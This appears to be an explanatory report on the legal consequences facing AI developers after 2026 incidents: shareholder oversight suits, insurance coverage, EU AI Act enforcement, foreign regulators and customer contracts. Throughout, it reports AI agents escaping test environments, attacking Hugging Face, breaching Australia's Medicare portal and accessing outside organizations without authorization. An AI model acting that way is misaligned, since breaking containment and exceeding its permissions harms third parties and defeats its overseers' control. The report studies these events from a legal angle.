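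A subpoena is a weaker red flag than a complaint because it may contain only questions. The board does not have to agree with the state. In 2016 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the chipmaker Qualcomm because they had considered warnings from antitrust regulators in several countries and chosen to contest them. But waiting is dangerous. Boeing's board formally resolved in February 2019 to delay its own inquiry until regulators had finished theirs, weeks before the second crash.

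Most oversight suits fail because the directors did something, even if it was not enough. McDonald's shareholders also sued its directors, and the same judge dismissed those claims because the facts did not suggest bad faith, according to another summary on JD Supra. OpenAI's directors could point to the stricter isolation of tests and the pause in some internal work on Astra after July. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack, so a shareholder would do better to focus on that period. Even then, the shareholder would have to show that those signs reached the board.

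A suit over a security failure is also weaker if the company broke no law. In 2022 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a case against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. The board had committees to oversee cybersecurity, though they had paid it little attention, and the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law. Delaware judges are much more willing to blame a board for tolerating illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. A finding that OpenAI's testing violated California law would therefore help its shareholders' case considerably, as would a proven violation of SB 53.

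### What an AI developer's records could prove

Like Blue Bell, OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on one kind of product, in their case AI, so a judge could readily treat control of their models as a central risk. Plaintiffs would struggle to argue that OpenAI's board had no system for overseeing that risk, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. They would more likely focus on what the committee learned and how it reacted.

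Board minutes are the best evidence of whether directors acted in bad faith. If a minute from June 2026 recorded that agents had escaped and that the directors ordered new safeguards, it would probably defeat a claim of bad faith. If it recorded that they heard about the escapes and did nothing, it would support one. Omissions can also hurt directors. The Boeing judge assumed that helpful facts missing from the records did not exist, according to the law firm Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021).

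An internal safety report proves what the people who wrote and read it knew. If it went no higher than the head of security, it supports a claim against that officer and perhaps a claim that the board had no working reporting system. It does not show that directors ignored a warning. Reports can matter in other lawsuits too. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, by the consultant Jorge Monroy, advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behavior as foreseeable. That advice is less relevant to a derivative suit in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries.

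Directors can cite a published safety framework as evidence that the company had a system on paper, and plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that the company understood the danger. A departure from the framework doesn't by itself prove that directors acted in bad faith, because an engineer may have skipped a step without the board's knowledge. The departure is more serious if directors publicly praised their own oversight. One Boeing director falsely claimed in public that the board met very quickly after the first crash to consider grounding the planes, and the judge treated his claims as proof that he knew what the board's job was.

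### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, including those of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty of oversight still applies, but the balancing requirement makes it easier for directors to defend spending on safety when shareholders complain, and harder to justify neglecting safety for profit.

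OpenAI's directors have even less discretion. When Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's 2025 restructuring, one condition was that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Board minutes showing that they postponed a safeguard to protect a launch date would be unusually damaging.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so Hugging Face can't, even though OpenAI's conduct affected it. The shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An employee share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

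### Access to records and courts

Boeing's shareholders had the director's email because Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue. An amendment in March 2025 narrowed this right, and shareholders can now normally obtain only formal records, such as minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get anything else, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. The limits are looser if the company kept no minutes at all. Under these rules, the Boeing email would probably have stayed private.

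The amendment does not limit a state's subpoena, so an attorney general can demand an internal report that never reached the board and quote it in a complaint that any shareholder can read. Delaware has thus made shareholders more dependent on public enforcement for evidence, which may link shareholder suits more closely to enforcement cases.

Since May 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla, Musk's carmaker, adopted the full 3% within days, when that stake was worth more than $30 billion. Texas also denies shareholders access to most company emails and text messages. If SpaceX uses the same threshold, few shareholders other than its managers and largest institutional investors could sue over Grok on its behalf.

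### The suit against Alphabet's board

The closest pending example involving a frontier developer did not follow a state's case. On 11 November 2026, five days before California sued OpenAI, the shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers in federal court in California. The defendants include the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* that Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight.

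Rosen alleges that the directors adopted an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. That would be worse than poor oversight, because directors who knowingly break the law breach their duty even if the company profits.

The Alphabet shareholder's complaint rests on copyright and biometric claims, and the warnings he cites come from private lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists cases by copyright holders and a $100 million settlement in an earlier biometric case. The complaint describes a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. These cases may be evidence that the directors knew of a legal risk, but not that they knew the training was illegal. The directors can argue that they considered the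 training fair use, a copyright exception that judges partly accepted in 2025 cases against Anthropic and Meta.

Rosen also says that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on 1.147 billion of its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risk. That is about $148 a share. The shares were trading at roughly twice that price by the end of the period, so Rosen would have to show that they were worth less than Alphabet paid at the time it bought them.

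He must also show reason to doubt that the board could decide impartially whether to sue. The suit names ten directors, so if they are the whole board, he needs to cast doubt on five. He may have some success arguing that other directors would hesitate to sue Page and Brin, who together hold 52.7% of the votes, according to the complaint.

Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar suit against Apple's leaders. The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) has a passage about voice recordings that matches the one in Rosen's complaint almost word for word. Lawyers evidently have a template for suing the boards of AI companies, and a state's complaint could give them stronger facts.

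### Whom the insurance covers

Directors rarely pay settlements themselves. Insurers paid the $237.5 million Boeing settlement. Directors' and officers' insurance is especially important in derivative suits because Delaware lets a company pay a director's legal expenses there, but not the settlement or judgment. Otherwise the company would be compensating itself with its own money.

A typical policy has three parts, which pay directors and officers directly when the company can't, reimburse the company when it pays on their behalf, and cover the company itself for some claims. The McDonald's ruling gave companies a reason to check that their officers have enough cover. *Delaware Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Oversight Duty*, by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, therefore discusses policy renewal.

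A listed company's directors' and officers' policy usually covers claims against the company itself only if they are securities claims. California sued two OpenAI entities and no individuals, so a standard listed-company policy would not cover that suit. Private companies such as OpenAI can often buy broader cover, but OpenAI's policy is not public. Florida's suit fits standard cover more easily because it names Altman personally.

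### When an investigation counts as a claim

Directors' and officers' insurance policies generally apply to claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the underlying events took place. Coverage therefore depends on how the policy defines a claim. A lawsuit qualifies. Many policies also include written demands for money or other relief, and formal investigations of an individual that begin with a subpoena. Investigations of the company itself often don't count as claims.

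Courts have reached different results because policies are worded differently. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the retailer Office Depot could not recover the costs of responding to an informal SEC inquiry. The same year, another appeals court ruled that the bond insurer MBIA could recover the costs of responding to subpoenas from New York's attorney general, because its policy covered informal investigative orders as well as formal ones.

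The letter from fifteen states may count as a claim, because its requests to OpenAI are arguably a written demand for relief. A company in this position will usually notify its insurer either way. Most policies let it report circumstances that may lead to a claim, so that a later lawsuit falls under the current year's policy.

### Why insurers seldom pay the fine

Most policies exclude fines, penalties and anything the law forbids insurers to cover. They also exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a final judgment establishes it. Until then, the insurer keeps paying legal costs and can pay for a settlement. This gives directors another reason to settle before trial.

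California is stricter. Section 533.5 of its Insurance Code forbids insurers to defend a company that the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, or to pay any resulting fine, penalty or restitution. The Ninth Circuit enforced the ban in 2021 against a retailer that California had sued, even though the retailer's policy promised to cover its defense. If California law governs OpenAI's insurance, the company will probably have to pay for its own defense against Bonta's main claims. It is less clear whether the company would also have to pay for its defense against his public nuisance claim.

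OpenAI could argue that Delaware law applies instead. Delaware's Supreme Court accepted that argument in 2021 for the food company Dole, which, like OpenAI, was based in California and incorporated in Delaware. The court held that insurers could cover even a fraud settlement. But that case concerned shareholder claims, and California's courts may not let a company use another state's law to insure against a California penalty.

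### One event, one limit

Policies usually treat all claims arising from related events as a single claim, made when the first one arrived. The company then pays only one deductible, but all the claims share one policy limit, and legal costs also count toward that limit.

Suppose Arden has $100 million of cover in each of two years. In the first year, its executives spend $20 million responding to a state's investigation. In the second, a class action costs $90 million and a derivative suit costs $40 million. Assume that all these costs otherwise qualify for cover and that there are no deductibles. If the claims are unrelated, the insurers pay $20 million from the first policy and $100 million from the second. If all three are related, the insurers pay $100 million in total, leaving $50 million uncovered.

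In 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court decided which insurance policies applied to an investor suit against the drug company Alexion. Alexion had told its insurers about an SEC investigation, and investors sued after that policy year ended. The court held that the suit arose from the circumstances Alexion had already reported, so only the earlier policies applied. By the same reasoning, a subpoena to an AI developer in 2026 could determine which policy pays for an investor suit in 2028.

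### Exclusions for AI

Insurers have also begun to exclude claims related to AI. In 2025 the American insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for policies including directors' and officers' insurance. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, including claims over a company's statements about AI or inadequate supervision of the technology. It would therefore exclude both an investor suit over a false safety promise and a derivative suit over poor oversight.

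AIG and Great American also filed AI exclusions with state regulators that year, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. These filings show which exclusions an insurer may sell, but they don't show which customers have accepted them. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Those apply to general liability insurance, which covers risks such as injuries and property damage, so they don't affect directors' cover.

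A policy with Berkley's exclusion would be almost worthless to OpenAI or Anthropic, since nearly any claim against their directors would involve AI. Alphabet could still use such a policy for disputes about advertising, and SpaceX for disputes about rockets. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to negotiate a narrower exclusion, pay more for specialist cover or set aside their own money. Without insurance, shareholders would also lose money, because very few directors could personally pay a settlement as large as Boeing's.

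## When do regulators in other countries follow?

Foreign regulators cannot enforce California's laws, and a California judgment would not prove that OpenAI had broken theirs, so they have to build their own cases under their own statutes. A state's case can supply them with facts, but they may get the same facts from the company, its victims or the press, sometimes before the state does.

### How a case crosses a border

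Regulators in other countries can most easily use evidence that is already public. Anyone in Brussels can read California's complaint against OpenAI and see that the company reported more than 80 losses of control. The figure proves nothing under European law, but it can help officials ask better questions. They may spend months arguing about what counts as an incident if they ask OpenAI for a list, so it may be easier to ask for whatever the company gave California about the losses of control it reported, since they already know that some record exists.

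Confidential evidence is harder to share. The California law that lets Bonta share subpoenaed material with other American prosecutors doesn't mention foreign ones. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) generally bars officials from disclosing business secrets from an AI case. The accused company can see the file, but may use what it finds there only in proceedings under the EU's AI law. Bonta's staff could still ask OpenAI for copies of what it sent to Brussels, and a California judge would then have to decide whether to order the company to provide them.

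Regulators may also hear of an incident separately, because the company has to report it to each of them. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent running on one of Arden's released models goes out of control and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and this seriously injures a patient. If the California and New York laws both apply, Arden has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. It must also tell the EU "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If the agent exposed patients' data, the hospital has 72 hours to tell France's privacy regulator.

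By the middle of March, four authorities on two continents would know about the incident without having heard from one another. If they all opened cases in April, they would seem to be following one another, although none had needed another's case to open its own.

Companies may have to file two reports within the EU, one for a model and another for a high-risk AI system built with it. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies covered by both duties to align their reporting processes where they can. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The facts in the report may still lead officials to ask for more.

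Each new inquiry also makes the company describe the same events again, and its answers may not match. Arden might tell California about 80 "losses of control", counting every time an agent went beyond its instructions, and tell Brussels about two "serious incidents". Both answers could be honest. But if Arden also assured Brussels that its agents rarely leave their test environments, the California figure could show that assurance to be misleading. The EU can punish a company for a misleading answer alone, so a state's complaint could give Brussels a new violation to pursue.

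### What the EU AI Office can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. The Act covers companies that offer such models in the EU, even if they have no office there (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

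The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. The Commission included loss of control and cyber offense among these risks in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of such models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

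The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover the Hugging Face attack if the five customer datasets that OpenAI's models reached contained Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In that case, the EU may not need to show a death, injury or catastrophic risk, none of which California could point to under SB 53.

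The European Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documents that a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The developer's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the response is incomplete or wrong.

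If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under the Commission's July regulation on procedure, officials can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), access to the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested.

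Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine. If the developer offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

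Losing the European market could easily cost a developer more than a fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, eight weeks without those sales would cost it about 3% of its annual revenue, as much as the maximum fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules negligently, so it doesn't have to prove intent.

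The maximum fine for SpaceX would be $560 million, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. If only the $3.2 billion from its AI business counted, the maximum would be $96 million. SpaceX would no doubt argue for the smaller figure, but even that is 96 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53. The maximum also grows with revenue, so a developer that doubles its revenue in 2026 could face twice as large a fine in 2027 as in 2026.

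The same 3% maximum applies to misleading answers, compared with 1% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission evidently has unusual leverage over what AI developers tell it.

Fines are unlikely to come quickly. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten.

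The AI Office may also have too few staff for several large cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office could save work by reusing evidence that others have published, which makes foreign complaints more valuable to it.

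### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials commented on the summer's incidents before any US state took formal action over them. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that they were responding to hacking incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The fifteen attorneys general signed their letter to OpenAI on 3 August.

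OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

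Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed the requests in public twice in October. On 9 October, at a special meeting the Commission had convened on loss-of-control incidents, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. They covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said that the office was also asking about outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

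On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the October requests sought more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet opened the investigations or accused either company of breaking the law.

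California's lawsuit cannot have prompted the October requests, because Bonta sued a month after they became public. It could have influenced the plan to open formal investigations, since the Commission had time to read the complaint before 4 December. But an investigation is also the normal next step when a company's answers are unsatisfactory, and neither the Commission nor Bloomberg's sources, as Stanciuc reports them, mentioned California.

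The incidents explain the EU's choice of companies better than American state lawsuits do. At least ten states were suing OpenAI, while none was publicly known to have sued Anthropic by early December, although nonprofits had. If the EU were following American prosecutors, it should have been tougher on OpenAI, but it sent requests to both companies about similar incidents and reportedly planned to investigate both. However, the states' action against OpenAI might have made EU officials more suspicious of the whole industry.

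### Does the AI Act cover a test before release?

The Commission may find it hard to win a case over these incidents, because the AI Act largely exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8), on the Act's scope, excludes them too. Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incident happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this dispute as central to the inquiries.

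The exemption has a sensible purpose. A university that trains an experimental model and never offers it to anyone shouldn't need to satisfy rules for commercial products. Developers also need to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and might test less if every experiment exposed them to a fine.

But other passages in the Act support the Commission. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, a developer should report a serious incident if "the development or use of the model" causes it (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). If events before release could not count, the word "development" would add little. Recitals can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles, so this argument alone may not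 be enough.

The European Commission also takes a broad view of when a model is on the market. According to its *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses only internally can fall under the rules if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If OpenAI's experimental models were also writing code for ChatGPT, the Commission could try to argue that the rules cover them. That would be harder if OpenAI ran them only in tests.

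Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in "real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escape well, even one in which the agent spends days inside another company's systems.

The simplest question may be what each company was already selling, because the exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market. It would not cover tests of a model that Europeans could already use. If the model was unreleased, the Commission could still ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risks of its released models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

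OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the attack on Hugging Face would punish it retroactively. Its agents carried out the attack in July 2026, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on what happened after 2 August, such as a failure to correct weak monitoring or a misleading answer to the October questions. A misleading answer could lead to a fine even if the tests themselves were exempt, though OpenAI might reply that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research.

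### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's experience with OpenAI began before Hugging Face's, in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

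Australia responded mainly by planning stricter rules. It had no equivalent of the AI Act, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 had relied largely on existing laws. A government in that position can't demand documents from a developer under an AI law, as the Commission can, so it has more reason to change the law.

This kind of reaction may cost OpenAI less than a lawsuit at first but more later. A new law can't easily punish the company for what happened in June, but it could add testing and reporting duties that last for years. However, those duties would also apply to OpenAI's rivals.

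The Australian government was reacting to an intrusion into its own systems, which would have been reason enough to act without any American case. It also learned of the intrusion about two months before California sued. If anything, the Australian incident influenced California's case. The complaint cites intrusions into foreign government health databases, which helped Bonta argue that the problem went beyond Hugging Face.

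### The Grok image cases

The fullest example of concern about an AI product spreading between regulators involves Grok, SpaceX's chatbot. In December 2025, X, the social network that SpaceX now also owns, gave its users a Grok image generator. Within weeks, users were making sexualized pictures of real people with it, mostly women and in some cases children. The pictures appeared publicly on X, so every regulator could see the problem at about the same time.

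| Date in 2026 | Authority | First major step | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Extended an existing investigation of X to the images | Searched X's Paris offices in February |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 23 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X | No fine over the images reported in coverage of the November suits |
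| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation | Ordered the company to stop two days later; no public result by late November |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation of X | No fine over the images reported in coverage of the November suits |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued SpaceX | Cases pending |

The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days in January. The blocks had the quickest effect, because a government can cut off a service without first proving a violation in court. X restricted the image generator during January, and the three countries restored access after receiving assurances from the company. Indonesia's block, the longest, lasted about three weeks.

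The European investigations are slower but could cost far more. Ofcom is using the UK's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining both manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, but for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, so that fine is not a cost of the Grok images.

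Privacy regulators in the UK and Ireland opened their own inquiries in February. In late November, The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026) reported that authorities in the UK, Spain, Ireland and France were investigating. After ten months of investigations, the company had faced a lot of legal work but apparently no large fine over the images.

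The EU also amended its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, Help Net Security reports. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, before the scandal, did not include this ban.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November after their own investigations. Virginia says the company advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, and removed standard safeguards to push a product that was lagging behind its rivals. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, makes similar accusations.

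According to Barmann, the states want better safeguards as well as money, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. The number of violations will be decided at trial. SpaceX's AI division replied that child sexual abuse material and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that anyone who tries to create them should be prosecuted.

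Malaysia's regulator and Ofcom had both contacted X before Indonesia blocked Grok. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia, but its regulator had already sent X formal notices on 3 and 8 January. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January, a week before it opened its investigation. Indonesia's decision may have made a block seem more acceptable to Malaysia, but it did not draw Malaysia's attention to the problem.

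No authority could have relied much on another's evidence in January either, because none had finished an investigation. Ofcom and Bonta both justified their inquiries mainly by citing reports about the images. The Commission cooperated with Ireland's media regulator, which has a role in EU cases against X because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. That cooperation may have strengthened the Commission's case, but it doesn't show that an Irish case led the Commission to open its own.

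Virginia and Oregon had ten months to learn from others, so influence is more plausible there. They sued on the same day and made similar claims, which suggests that they coordinated. The News International mentions the foreign investigations as background, but the statements it and Barmann quote from the two attorneys general are about what Grok did and how the company sold it. California announced its inquiry in January but still had not sued when Virginia and Oregon did. The Grok cases therefore look mostly like separate reactions to the same images, with some cooperation between neighbors.

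### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

An older case offers clearer evidence that one regulator can prompt others to act. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The authority cited a recent leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of an age check. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and more ways to object.

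Two weeks after the ban, the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national privacy regulators meet, discussed the Italian action and set up a task force on ChatGPT. It said the task force would help regulators cooperate and share information about possible enforcement. The Board named the Italian action as the subject of its discussion, whereas no authority in the Grok or OpenAI inquiries is known to have named an earlier case in this way.

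Other European privacy regulators could readily follow Italy because they all enforced the same privacy law, so an Italian argument about training data could work in Spain with little change. They also already met regularly on a common board. OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time, so no single regulator was in charge and each could open its own case. Spain did so on the day the task force was announced. California and the European Commission have no common AI law or board of this kind, which makes it harder for one to follow the other's case.

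The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, almost 21 months after the ban. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate and said it would appeal.

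## Do business customers leave?

Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI almost 21 months after banning ChatGPT. A business that loses confidence in an AI developer can act much faster, because it doesn't have to prove that the developer broke the law. But its freedom to leave depends on its contract, its own regulators and how hard the model would be to replace.

### What the contracts allow

The OpenAI Services Agreement is the company's standard contract with business customers. In the May 2025 version, the clauses on security, suspension, termination and warranties don't oblige OpenAI to tell customers that a government is investigating it. A customer on these terms would have learned of Alabama's subpoena from Alabama's press release. Some details may now differ. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and large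 customers can negotiate their own terms.

The 2025 terms give customers only a few ways to leave early. Either side can end the contract if the other becomes insolvent or commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days. A customer can also leave if OpenAI materially reduces what the service does or weakens its overall security, but it has only five business days to react. A state's lawsuit is not grounds for leaving, though it might help a customer indirectly by revealing that OpenAI had broken a security promise in the contract. But the July attack came from an internal test, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected, so most customers would struggle to call it a breach of contract.

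Ending a contract early without a valid reason can be expensive. Suppose a bank has promised to pay Arden, the invented AI company, $1.2 million over the year from 1 March, in equal monthly payments, on terms like OpenAI's. A state sues Arden on 1 September. If the bank ends the contract that day, it immediately owes the remaining $600,000 and must also pay a new supplier. If it waits, it can give notice in January and let the contract expire at the end of February. Arden may well lose the bank because of the lawsuit, but only six months later, and it still collects the full $1.2 million.

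Customers would have a better argument if the developer had promised to obey the law. In its terms for US government buyers, offered through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services. That promise might not cover an illegal test of an unreleased model, because the customer never received the model. A customer worried about such tests would need a broader promise, and would still have to show that the developer broke the law, not just that a state had accused it.

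Indemnities are also narrow. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party sues them. OpenAI's main indemnity covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as copyrights, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. If an AI agent leaked a hospital's records and patients sued the hospital, this kind of indemnity would not cover the hospital's costs.

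The hospital could still bring a breach of contract claim against OpenAI, but the 2025 terms cap most claims at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. California accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a finding against the company could help a customer argue that the cap doesn't apply. The customer would have to make that argument in arbitration and show that the same misconduct caused its own loss.

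### How banks review their suppliers

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other main US banking regulators issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies. They expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the supplier afterwards and plan how to end the relationship. The guidance isn't binding law, but examiners assess how well banks manage these risks. The regulators expect the most care where a supplier's failure would seriously harm the bank or its customers.

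The regulators say a bank may consider pending litigation when it assesses a supplier's finances. They also suggest that contracts require suppliers to report serious incidents and enforcement actions, which goes further than the OpenAI clauses described above.

A bank's next step depends on how it uses the model. If its marketing department uses ChatGPT to draft emails, the reviewer may write a short note about California's lawsuit and do nothing more. If the model helps decide which payments to block as fraudulent, the reviewer will want to know whether the monitoring failures affected only OpenAI's experiments or also the product the bank buys. The bank might postpone any new use of the model until it gets an answer.

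Independent auditors have examined OpenAI's security, and under the 2025 terms customers can request the latest audit reports once a year. But those audits cover the services OpenAI sells, so the reports may contain little about the environment from which the agents escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. A reviewer would find those publications more useful, but would have new questions about them because of California's figure of more than 80 losses of control.

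In the European Union, the equivalent duties are binding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers and have a tested exit plan for any supplier that supports an important function. The contract for such a function must also require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect its service.

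DORA also requires contracts that let the financial firm leave if the supplier significantly breaks the law or shows evidence of weaknesses in managing technology risks. A European bank therefore can't use terms like OpenAI's 2025 terms for these services without an addendum. Even with the addendum, California's complaint alone probably wouldn't establish that OpenAI had broken the law. Evidence of weak risk management might be easier to find, because OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The bank could have used that admission in July, before any state had acted.

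Neither the US guidance nor DORA requires a bank to drop a supplier just because a state has sued it. A delay while the bank asks questions is more likely, and a developer that sells to hundreds of banks may have to answer the same questions from each one.

### When a government order interrupts the service

Customers may also fear that a court will take away a product they depend on. California wants court orders on how OpenAI tests its models (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). Such an order wouldn't normally affect models that businesses already use, though it could delay the next one. If a judge did restrict a released model, the 2025 terms would let OpenAI suspend access to comply with the law.

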